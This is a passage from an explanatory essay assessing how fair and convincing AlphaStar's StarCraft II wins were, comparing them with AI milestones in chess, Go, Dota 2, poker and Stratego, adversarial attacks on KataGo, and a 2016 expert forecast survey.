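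AlphaStar may have had weaknesses of this kind. After the ladder test, MaNa told DeepMind he could still spot some. In the thread with franzji, a user who had watched the ladder replays claimed that AlphaStar repeatedly walked into the same trap. A forum comment is weak evidence, and MaNa might have been wrong. A longer match would have settled the question, because the human could have tried the same trick several times.

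The December matches were against named professionals, but they did not test this either, because the players faced a new program in each game and had nothing to study beforehand. MaNa's live game, which he won, came closer, since he had already played five games against similar programs. But that game was against a different, less thoroughly trained program, so his win doesn't show how much the experience helped.

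A better test would match one fixed program against a current champion who used his own equipment and could study the program's replays in advance. DeepMind published all of AlphaStar's ladder games in October 2019, so a champion could have prepared for a match. The match would also have to be much longer than an ordinary tournament one. If the program won 60% of its games, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval would rise above 50% after a little over 90 games, or about two weeks at seven games a day.

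## Speed, sight and the fairness of the contest

When AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a person placed its stones on the board and entered the position into the computer. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) points out that a camera and a robotic arm could have done this without making AlphaGo a better Go player or the match any fairer. Go players take turns, both see the whole board, and putting down a stone takes no skill.

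A StarCraft player has to move a camera around the map to find out what is happening, then carry out decisions with a mouse and keyboard before the situation changes. If two players have equally good judgement, the faster one will usually win. So a program that beats a professional may have made better decisions, but it may also have seen more or acted faster.

### Seven kinds of fairness

Canaan and colleagues start from the common view in sport that a competition is unfair if one side gains a substantial advantage from circumstances that shouldn't affect the game. Which circumstances those are depends on the game. Physical strength should matter in weightlifting, for example, but chess would be unfair if physically stronger players got better pieces. Their paper lists seven dimensions on which a human and a program can differ.

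| Dimension | Question | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides get the same information in the same form? | Got a list of units, not a picture of the screen |
| Output | Can both act in the same ways, equally fast and precisely? | Sent commands directly to the game |
| Experience | Have both played the same amount? | Up to 200 years of play |
| Knowledge | Do both have the same prepared information? | Learned from 971,000 human games |
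| Compute | Do both have the same computing power? | Trained on 384 TPUs, played on one graphics processor |
| Psychology | Do stress and tiredness affect both? | No stress or tiredness |
| Common sense | Do both know about the world outside the game? | Knew only StarCraft |

In contests between humans, usually only differences in input and output raise questions of fairness, which is why some sports have weight classes. People treat other differences, such as knowing more or staying calm, as part of a player's skill, and may admire them.

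AlphaStar had far more experience than any human player. At ten minutes a game, 200 years of play is about 10 million games, while a professional who played 50 games a day for ten years would reach about 180,000. This is a good reason to doubt that AlphaStar learned as efficiently as people do, but it doesn't make its play less skilful.

Humans had the advantage in common sense. Most people would know not to block the exit from their own base with buildings, but according to Korzekwa, players on the ladder met opponents they took to be AlphaStar that did this.

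The dispute about AlphaStar was mainly over what it could see and how it could act. In an informal survey by Korzekwa, 20 people rated 12 possible reasons for its victory over MaNa. They gave the highest ratings to its peak speed and its view of the map.

### Average speed and peak speed

DeepMind said that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute (APM) in its games against TLO and MaNa, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. The forum report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* gives average APMs of 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. According to HEXUS, DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won through "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its interface.

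Average speed is misleading because much of a StarCraft game is quiet, and a few seconds of fighting can decide the outcome. So Korzekwa examined recordings of the MaNa games in five-second stretches. In the second game, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa 270. In their fastest stretches, AlphaStar reached 495 APM and MaNa 615, so MaNa appears to have been faster at his peak as well as on average.

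MaNa's actions per minute (APM) peaked early in the game, when he had little to do. He was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, possibly to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak during the battle that probably won it the game. It kept its army together while avoiding dangerous positions, concentrated its fire on the most vulnerable enemies and lifted others off the ground to disable them. At 495 APM, it issued about 41 commands in five seconds, and most of them needed precise timing.

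Players can also reach a very high APM by holding down a key. Korzekwa found a ten-second stretch in which Serral reached 600 APM, with about a third of the commands coming from keys held down to turn larvae into new units. TLO's average of 678 probably also comes largely from held keys, since Korzekwa describes a very fast human as averaging "well over 300". Korzekwa also played two games against the built-in opponent, adding as many pointless commands as he could in one of them. This raised his APM from 50 to 130, but he did about equally well in both games.

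He examined 15 recordings of games between professionals to find out how fast people act in combat. The players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but their peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350. A few were higher, but these seemed to include production commands or repeated clicks. He found no clear case of a human exceeding 400 to 450 useful commands a minute in a fight, and one player won with a combat peak of only 215.

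AlphaStar's speed in combat peaked at nearly 500 actions per minute (APM) or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa counted 14 occasions when it averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of fighting, and six when it averaged over 500 APM for more than five seconds. He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics assumed.

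Korzekwa isn't a StarCraft expert, and he had to judge by eye whether a player was mainly fighting. His software also misplaced some events by a few seconds, which matters because each measurement covers only five seconds. But the gap between 200–350 and nearly 500 is large, and these errors would have to be strongly biased in one direction to account for it. So DeepMind's claim that clicking speed didn't explain the victories is hard to accept.

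AlphaStar was also more accurate. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* quotes DeepMind as saying that AlphaStar's actions "may be more precise". In a crowded battle, a human sometimes clicks on the wrong unit. AlphaStar specified the unit it wanted and couldn't misclick, so 300 of its commands probably achieved more than 300 of MaNa's.

### The whole map at once

In the December games, AlphaStar could see the whole map at once, except for what the fog of war hid. MaNa could see only one screen in detail, plus a small overview map, so he had to keep moving his camera to follow the game. Korzekwa's APM figures don't include those camera movements. AlphaStar could also fight in several places at once, which Korzekwa says it did to great effect.

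DeepMind said that versions with a camera did about as well after enough training. Then MaNa beat the camera version in January. Rock Paper Shotgun stressed that AlphaStar had lost without one of its superhuman advantages. A columnist at The Escapist, who had himself complained about the whole-map view, doubted that removing it caused the loss.

The camera may well have contributed to the loss. Korzekwa noticed that the new version was worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and split its army less readily. But the new version had also trained for less time, which may explain the loss just as well. The programs that beat MaNa in December had won 94% of their training games against programs with as little training as the camera version, so it would probably have been much weaker than them even with a full view of the map.

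MaNa, who by then had some practice against AlphaStar, also found a form of harassment that it handled very badly. One game can't separate the effects of the camera, the shorter training and MaNa's experience. To separate them, DeepMind would have had to train two programs equally, one with a camera and one without, and have both play many games against the same people.

Vinyals and colleagues later ran a limited comparison using networks that had only copied human games. The version without a camera beat the built-in elite bot 96% of the time, compared with 87% for the version with one. The camera made the game harder for AlphaStar at that stage, but the test doesn't show whether league training would have eliminated the difference.

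### DeepMind's new limits

For the ladder test later in 2019, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera view and stricter limits on its actions. DeepMind (2019) called these "professionally approved conditions". AlphaStar could carry out at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun, in *We spoke to Google about their AI*, that there were also limits over longer periods to keep the average reasonable.

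This was a substantial change. A rate of 264 actions a minute is well within the range that Korzekwa found for professionals in combat, and only slightly more than half of AlphaStar's combat peaks in December. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because DeepMind counted actions differently from the game.

Vinyals and colleagues also published the APM the game recorded on the ladder. The middle column gives the APM that players exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

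| Race and player | Average | 99.9% level | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, AlphaStar | 200 | 554 | 755 |
| Terran, humans | 260 | 789 | 890 |
| Protoss, AlphaStar | 205 | 537 | 621 |
| Protoss, humans | 234 | 907 | 1,814 |
| Zerg, AlphaStar | 259 | 823 | 1,192 |
| Zerg, humans | 317 | 1,663 | 4,199 |

AlphaStar was slower by every measure, but the human peaks include many wasted actions. A player at 4,199 APM would be issuing 70 commands a second, which is possible only by holding down a key or doing something similar. AlphaStar's own peaks are well above 264, presumably because the limit didn't apply to duplicate actions. Vinyals and colleagues also compared "effective" actions, a StarCraft II count meant to exclude redundant ones, but this count doesn't separate fighting from production. The limit of 22 actions is better evidence that AlphaStar no longer won its battles through sheer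 speed.

AlphaStar's reaction time is harder to compare with a human's. AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and act on it. It also decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later. It would respond to an enemy that appeared halfway through a wait of that length after 185 + 110 = 295 milliseconds, but to one that appeared just before the next look after about 110 milliseconds.

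Canaan and colleagues mention 200 milliseconds as a reaction time comparable, at least in theory, to a human's. By that measure, AlphaStar was sometimes slower than a person and sometimes faster. It could also choose to look more often when it predicted a fight. If it did, it reacted faster in battle than its average delay over a whole game would suggest.

AlphaStar kept some advantages under the new limits. It received a list of units with details that humans have to infer or remember, such as how soon a visible enemy could fire again. It could select any group of its own units, wherever they were. It could also target places outside its camera view more accurately than a person can, although it was less accurate than a person within that view.

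Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar didn't seem to exploit its extra abilities, because it had learned from human play. They rely partly on TLO, who found AlphaStar's control "excellent and precise" but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. He also noticed that AlphaStar no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places at once.

TLO had lost five games to the earlier version, so he was in a good position to notice the difference. But he had also advised DeepMind on the limits and co-authored the paper, so his approval was not independent. MaNa and another professional, Diego Schwimer, also gave advice, but TLO's is the only published statement.

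### How much speed AlphaStar needed

In its ablations, DeepMind tested versions of AlphaStar with different action limits. The rating was 1,540 with the normal limit and 1,536 with half as many actions. It fell to about 1,400 with a quarter of the actions and to 1,145 with a tenth.

More speed didn't help either. When the researchers doubled or removed the limit, the rating fell to about 1,400. They suggest that the faster programs may have perfected their micro in training instead of learning a variety of strategies.

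If these results carry over to games against people, DeepMind could have halved AlphaStar's speed with almost no loss of playing strength, and very few people would still have complained about its speed. But DeepMind trained and tested these versions on the same small scale as its other ablations, and reports no ladder games with the lower limit.

### Whether speed should count

Some people think the limits were a mistake. Canaan and colleagues cite Haomiao Huang, who argued that AlphaStar's purpose was to develop methods for difficult real-world problems, so it was good that it had found a strategy that made the most of its strengths. They agree that the ability to act very often, or to take in more information than a person can, could be extremely useful outside games. A car's automatic brakes, for example, should react faster than a human driver.

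A reader of Korzekwa's article made a different objection, that people can already click fast enough to control individual units if they know in advance where to click. They don't do it in real games because they can't decide quickly enough what each unit should do. DeepMind's AlphaZero would easily beat a human at speed chess, and nobody would attribute that to how fast it moved the pieces. On this view, AlphaStar could control its units quickly because it thought quickly.

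A player's speed in battle depends partly on thinking, since every useful command requires a decision. Dexterity probably matters too, because clicking on the right soldier in a moving crowd is much harder than clicking on spots known in advance. And a program that is very good at deciding which wounded soldier to pull back may still be bad at working out what its opponent is planning.

Another reason for the limits, according to Vinyals and colleagues, is that removing the physical constraints on players "changes the nature of the game". A type of unit that is fairly balanced when people control it may be close to unbeatable when a program moves each one perfectly. The best strategy might then be to build as many of that unit as possible, and a program that won this way would have won a simpler game than the one humans play.

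Whether speed should count depends on what the milestone is meant to measure. AlphaStar's December victories count in full if the test is whether a machine can beat a professional by any means the rules allow, but they are much weaker evidence of strategic ability. Korzekwa prefers a test of strategy because we already know that computers are fast. He thought AlphaStar's success meant either that AI could plan ahead and weigh competing priorities, or that StarCraft required less of this than people had supposed. The faster AlphaStar was in battle, the more likely the second explanation is.

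The ladder results are therefore better evidence about strategy than the 5–0 score against MaNa, even though most of the opponents were weaker than he was. The ladder games still weren't completely fair. Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair contest would require a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human's history. They also warn against taking the demand for fairness too far. A robotic arm on a real keyboard would satisfy some critics, but building one would distract researchers from the game.

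### The challenge to T1

DeepMind tightened AlphaStar's limits only after people complained about the first matches. In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed limits in advance when he challenged T1, the South Korean team who were then League of Legends world champions, to play Grok 5, a forthcoming model from his company xAI. In League of Legends, two teams of five compete, each player controls one character, and the fog of war hides much of the map.

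IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* describes the terms of the match, under which Grok would watch a monitor through a camera, with eyesight no better than a person's, and would react and click no faster than a professional. T1 replied that it was ready.

Its star player, Lee Sang-hyeok, known as Faker, later discussed the match on South Korean television with Lee Sedol, who warned that Grok would be extremely dangerous for Faker if it had no limits, because humans take time to react. Faker said the two sides would set a limit on reaction speed, so that judgement and movement would decide the match (NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話：人類的直覺AI是無法完全趕上的*).

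Musk's terms on sight are stricter than DeepMind's were, because Grok would have to recognise everything from an image. His terms on speed are less clear. "No faster than a professional" could mean average or peak speed, and a professional's peak may consist mostly of wasted clicks. The reported terms also put no limit on precision.

They also don't cover communication. Human teammates have to talk to each other, while a single program controlling all five characters would not. Canaan and colleagues quote a complaint that an earlier program for Dota 2, a similar team game, played like a team with "programmable mice and telepathy".

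The match had no date as of April 2026, and English-language news up to 27 November 2026 carried no report of it. Faker is famous enough that a match would have been widely reported, so it had probably not taken place by then. T1 is also no longer the reigning world champion, so even a fair win for Grok would now be over a former champion. After three titles in a row, T1 lost its semi-final at the 2026 world championship 3–1 to the Chinese team Bilibili Gaming on 9 November, as Mein-MMO's *T1 scheitert bei den Worlds 2026, sorgt sogar bei Kommentatoren für Freudentränen* (2026) reported.

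## How the victories in chess, Go and Dota 2 compare

AlphaStar beat MaNa 5–0, a wider margin than in any of the famous human defeats in other games. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by a single point in 1997, a year after he had beaten an earlier version 4–2. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go in 2016, and a later version beat Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. OpenAI Five beat the team OG 2–0 in a best-of-three Dota 2 match in 2019.

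| Program and year | Opponent | Score | Restrictions | Human knowledge | Available for rematches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Kasparov, reigning chess champion | 3½–2½ | None | Experts' rules and opening moves | No |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Lee, winner of many international titles | 4–1 | None | Human games | No |
| AlphaGo, 2017 | Ke, ranked first in the world | 3–0 | None | Human games | No |
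| OpenAI Five, 2019 | OG, reigning Dota 2 champions | 2–0 | 17 of 117 characters, some items removed | No human games, but hand-written rewards and scripts | For four days |
| AlphaStar, 2018 | MaNa, a leading professional | 5–0 | One map, Protoss only | Human games | No, though later versions played on the ladder |

None of these matches was long enough to prove much alone. An evenly matched program would beat Lee at least 4–1 about 19% of the time, Ke 3–0 about 13% of the time, and OG 2–0 25% of the time. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. Ignoring draws, an equal player would do at least that well half the time. An evenly matched program would beat MaNa 5–0 about 3% of the time.

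Kasparov in chess and OG in Dota 2 were reigning world champions when they lost, but MaNa had never been a world champion in StarCraft. Go has several major international tournaments but no single world title, so "world champion" describes Lee only loosely, and Ke was ranked above him in 2016.

Kasparov also argued that he should have been able to see Deep Blue's earlier games before the match, a complaint MaNa could have made too. IBM's team had prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected from him, but Canaan and colleagues note that none of that preparation came up in the games.

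### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned

Deep Blue evaluated positions using features that human experts had written and tuned for chess. AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions from human games, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and DeepMind then extended the method in AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero starts from the rules and random play. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it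 hasn't tried often. The share of the search spent on each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than *p* because the search has looked ahead.

Once the game is over, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where *z* is the actual result and the sum runs over all the moves. (The full formula also includes a penalty for large weights.) The first part brings the network's estimate closer to what happened, and the second brings its move probabilities closer to the search's.

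Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 30%, but the search spends 70% of its effort on B because the positions that follow look better. Training then raises the network's probability for B. The next search starts from a better guess, so it spends less time on A and can look further ahead after B. Over millions of positions, the network and the search improve each other.

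AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each of chess, shogi and Go. It beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo at shogi with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. At Go, it won 60–40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of training, though that training used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate practice games.

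AlphaZero's opponents in chess, shogi and Go were other programs. Programs had already passed the best people in all three games, so a match against a human champion would have added little. AlphaZero's results were evidence about the method, since the same algorithm worked in all three games with almost no adjustment. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, says it was the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong.

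AlphaZero's generality had limits. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Canaan and colleagues also report that Gary Marcus objected to the claim that AlphaZero learned from a blank slate. He pointed out that people had supplied the rules and the tree search, and that the program couldn't play a variation of a game without more training.

Even so, AlphaZero is better evidence of a general method than another win over a champion would have been, because it didn't need a record of expert human play. AlphaStar did need one, and failed in tests without human data. However, AlphaZero's search relied on knowing exactly what each move would do, which isn't possible for a StarCraft program.

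### OpenAI Five and its smaller version of Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. As in StarCraft, the game runs in real time and a fog of war hides much of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) claims that OpenAI Five was the first AI system to beat the world champions at an esport. AlphaStar's formal record includes no comparable win, because its 4–1 series against Serral was casual and he played on unfamiliar equipment.

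But OG played OpenAI Five in a smaller version of the game than the one in which they had won their title. Teams normally choose from 117 heroes, and OpenAI Five supported only 17. This cut the number of ways to pick two teams of five different heroes from about 22 quadrillion to about 4.9 million. Most of the missing combinations are probably bad, but choosing heroes that the other team can't handle is part of a professional's skill. OpenAI Five had trained only on the smaller game, while OG had practised for the full one.

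OpenAI also removed four items that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have been technically complicated. AlphaStar, by contrast, had to control many units, which is a basic part of StarCraft.

OpenAI Five learned without human games. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against older ones. Its developers used their familiarity with Dota 2 to choose rewards for things like collecting resources as well as for winning. They also wrote scripts that set the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities. OpenAI Five therefore relied less on human examples than AlphaStar did, and more on its programmers' rules.

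Five days after beating OG, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, but 3,140 of those wins came from games that people abandoned. It won 99.0% of the games that people finished.

Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five at least once, and according to Canaan and colleagues, one team won ten games in a row. A team with a 1% chance of winning each game would essentially never do that, so this team had presumably found a weakness that others had missed. There was no sign of such a weakness in OG's two losses to OpenAI Five.

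### How long the lead lasted

Within two months of OpenAI Five's match against OG, OpenAI had trained a stronger version from scratch. It used about a fifth of the computing power and beat the original in over 98% of games. Neither version has become a standard opponent that a new champion can challenge.

A further problem with esports is that publishers keep changing the rules. OpenAI had to adapt its program to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the OG match, and modified the program more than twenty times over ten months. Blizzard also changes StarCraft II, so an unmaintained program may end up playing a version that professionals no longer use, whereas a chess program from 1997 can still play a legal game today.

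In Go, anyone can check whether computers are still ahead, because KataGo, a program that learns by a method similar to AlphaZero's, is free and runs on an ordinary computer. Professionals train with it. In July 2026 the top-ranked human, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played three games against it in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap, which usually means starting with extra stones on the board.

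Shin beat KataGo 2–1. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning had briefly passed 99%. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

The size of the handicap shows how much stronger the program was. The Korea Times reported that Shin began the third game with an estimated lead of 18.5 points. He won by 11.5, so he lost about seven points of his lead even in his most convincing game. If the handicap was worth the same in the second game, he lost about 14 points of it there. Shin had said beforehand that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, and afterwards he wasn't confident that he could win consistently even with two stones.

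He had also spent months studying KataGo. Lee Sedol couldn't prepare that way for AlphaGo in 2016, and neither could MaNa for AlphaStar. Opponents can practise against a public program, and if they still need a handicap, the result is much more convincing than a surprise victory.

StarCraft II has nothing comparable. In 2020 Volz and Naujoks described AlphaStar as the only known program that played the game well. DeepMind has published AlphaStar's replays but not the finished program. DI-star is open source, but no current champion is known to have played a long series against it.

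A simpler game suggests what better evidence would look like. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play Generals.io, an RTS game on a grid of at most 23 by 23 squares. Players build armies, capture territory and look for the enemy's general under a fog of war. Each player can make only one move every half second, so fast clicking matters far less than in StarCraft.

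The program trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It learned only from wins and losses, without human games or a league of exploiters. An untrained program would almost never find the enemy general by chance on a full-sized map, so the two generals started close together in early training and gradually farther apart later.

The researchers then left one fixed version on the public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82% of its rated games against humans. Its records against the two highest-rated players were 189–67 and 32–18. The first player, whom the community considers the best ever, had 256 games to look for a weakness but won only about a quarter of them. The training code and replays are public.

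The Generals.io result shows that researchers can run a long, open test of a real-time strategy program, and that a university group can afford one. It doesn't show that AlphaStar could have succeeded without human data, because Generals.io is far simpler than StarCraft, with no choice of units or buildings.

### Programs trained to find a weakness

KataGo is stronger than human players, but weaker players could still beat it with the right trick. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs called adversaries solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, whereas a program in ordinary self-play learns from both sides of its games. It could also run KataGo's network on any position to see how KataGo would respond, which helped it plan traps.

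Training the best adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million steps, which can take more than an hour a move on a good home computer.

The adversary won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the whole ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at 99% until just before the capture. The adversary was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it, yet it could beat KataGo, which could beat any professional on even terms. Circular results like this are common among StarCraft programs, but they were a surprise at the top level of Go.

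People could also learn the strategy. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, which would normally make a win impossible.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but its win rate recovered after more training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences, one of which consisted of nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve.

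| KataGo's defence | Steps searched per move | Best new adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

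The rows aren't directly comparable, because they differ in the adversary and the amount of search. The 91% came from a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Most of the other results came from variations on the ring attack. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program that used a transformer, a different kind of neural network, but ring attacks beat it too.

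The nine-round experiment matters most for StarCraft. After the last round, the defender could beat every earlier attacker, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of their games. The results against the earlier attackers alone would have made the defender look robust.

The same caution applies to AlphaStar's league, whose main exploiters also became less successful as training went on. KataGo shows that a program can learn to beat all its old attackers and still lose to a new one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a league of many programs might do better than ordinary self-play, but nobody outside DeepMind can test that on the finished AlphaStar without access to it.

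MaNa found weaknesses in AlphaStar after facing it several times, but no human is known to have played hundreds of games against a single version. KataGo had been public for about three years, and many professionals had used it, before anyone is known to have exploited its weakness involving ring-shaped groups of stones. AlphaStar's 90 ladder games are unlikely to have revealed all of its weaknesses.

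KataGo is still far stronger than humans in ordinary games of Go. In the account of his deciding game, Shin won by quietly securing territory, with no ring involved. The adversaries show that a system can beat every champion in normal play and still make blunders that a beginner could learn to avoid. This matters a good deal if we want to infer from a victory that a system would be reliable elsewhere.

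### Hidden information without the clock

StarCraft combines hidden information with real-time play, and chess and Go have neither. Poker and Stratego have hidden information but are turn-based, so a program can't win at them by acting faster than a human.

Hidden information changes what a good move is. Suppose a poker player bets $100 into a pot of $100. His opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even if exactly one bet in three is a bluff. If the player never bluffs, a sensible opponent will fold, and the player's strong hands will earn less. If he bluffs too often, the opponent will always call. Unlike a chess move, the right way to play a poker hand therefore depends on how the player would have played the hands he doesn't have.

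Libratus handled hidden information well enough to beat champion poker players in two-player games in 2017, two years before AlphaStar's matches became public. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it made unusually large bets that the best humans did not use at the time. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker. A StarCraft victory was therefore not needed to show that programs could cope with at least small amounts of hidden information.

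Stratego has far more hidden information than Texas hold'em poker. It is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that the leading poker methods need more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows. That number is little more than a thousand in Texas hold'em, while a Stratego player's pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways.

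DeepMind tried to get round this with DeepNash, which learned by self-play and did not search during games. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the largest Stratego website and came third in the rankings. This is a very strong result, but DeepNash was still weaker than the best humans.

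Three years later, Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, which also learned without human games. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the play so far. Before each move, Ataraxos samples several plausible arrangements from these predictions, tests its options against each and adjusts its choice. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The match was better designed than any in AlphaStar's record because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for every win or draw. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played 40 more games against Ataraxos and won only two.

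The best humans stayed ahead in Stratego for more than six years after AlphaStar beat MaNa. If AlphaStar's success had come mainly from reasoning about a hidden opponent, we might have expected AI to beat the best humans sooner at a slow board game with hidden pieces, especially as DeepMind worked on it. This is only suggestive, because DeepMind put less effort into Stratego than into StarCraft, and the games hide information differently. A StarCraft player can send a worker to look at the enemy's base, but a Stratego player normally has to risk a piece to identify one of the opponent's.

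Perolat and colleagues similarly describe StarCraft and Dota 2 as games in which players make most decisions quickly and by instinct, and Stratego as a test of slow, deliberate reasoning. On that view, AlphaStar's victories are better evidence of AI's ability to make fast decisions under uncertainty, while Ataraxos's victories in Stratego are better evidence of its ability to plan against an opponent with hidden information.

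### Which milestone was clearest

Chess gave the clearest result if the test is whether a program beat the reigning world champion under the game's ordinary rules, as Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Dota 2 comes second because the match left out some of the game's heroes, and StarCraft II comes last. But Deep Blue's methods were so specific to chess that its win was little evidence of AI progress in other fields.

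AlphaStar's ladder record is probably a better test of AI against strong human players in a complete esport than OpenAI Five's record. AlphaStar played all three StarCraft races on the ladder, while OpenAI Five played far more people, but only in a restricted version of Dota 2.

Go was the clearest milestone overall, mostly because of what happened after the match with Lee. If DeepMind had stopped in 2016, the evidence would have been limited to five games by a program that learned from human experts. AlphaZero then showed that the human games were unnecessary and that the method also worked in chess and shogi. KataGo made a superhuman program available to everyone, which let researchers discover its weaknesses. StarCraft II has had no equivalent of AlphaZero or KataGo.

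## Expert forecasts of a StarCraft victory

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers conducted in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It asked when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, including beating the best StarCraft II players. Of the 1,634 people contacted, all of whom had published at one of two leading conferences in 2015, 352 (21%) replied. Each answered questions about only four tasks, so 24 gave a forecast for StarCraft. Together, they gave AI an even chance of succeeding within six years, or by the middle of 2022.

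AI Impacts, a research group that helped run the survey, published the full questions in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The program had to beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". The question described StarCraft as a game of long-term strategy and hidden enemies, but it set no limit on how fast the program could act, so a program could have met the standard through speed alone. It also didn't specify the races, the maps or the number of games.

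The survey asked when each task would be feasible, and defined a feasible task as one that a top laboratory could do within a year if it chose to. Respondents were supposed to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to.

### StarCraft and Go side by side

AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol at Go, so the survey asked about a harder task, beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. The question included outside estimates that AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself and Lee 50,000 in his life, a ratio of 2,000 to 1.

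Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

| Median answer | StarCraft | Go with human-sized practice |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 3.5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 5 | 8.5 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 10 | 19.5 |
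| Chance within 10 years | 70% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 90% | 25% |
| Chance within 50 years | 99% | 60% |

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three numbers, which gave a probability for every future year. They then averaged the curves. The average for StarCraft reached 50% after 6 years, and the average for Go after 17.6 years, around the start of 2034.

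The researchers expected StarCraft with unlimited practice to be much easier for AI than Go with only as much practice as a human gets. They seem to have thought that learning efficiently was the hard part. AlphaStar played far more games than any human could, so its victories are little evidence of progress on the ability these researchers expected AI to take longest to develop.

The six-year forecast combines answers from two ways of asking, which produced very different results. For the Go task, the median answer was a 90% chance within 19.5 years among people who named a year, but only a 25% chance within 20 years among people who named a probability. For StarCraft, the median chance within ten years was 90% or 70%, depending on the question. Each median comes from a small group (about a dozen people for StarCraft), and Grace and colleagues didn't know which way of asking was more accurate.

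### Whether AlphaStar changed researchers' expectations

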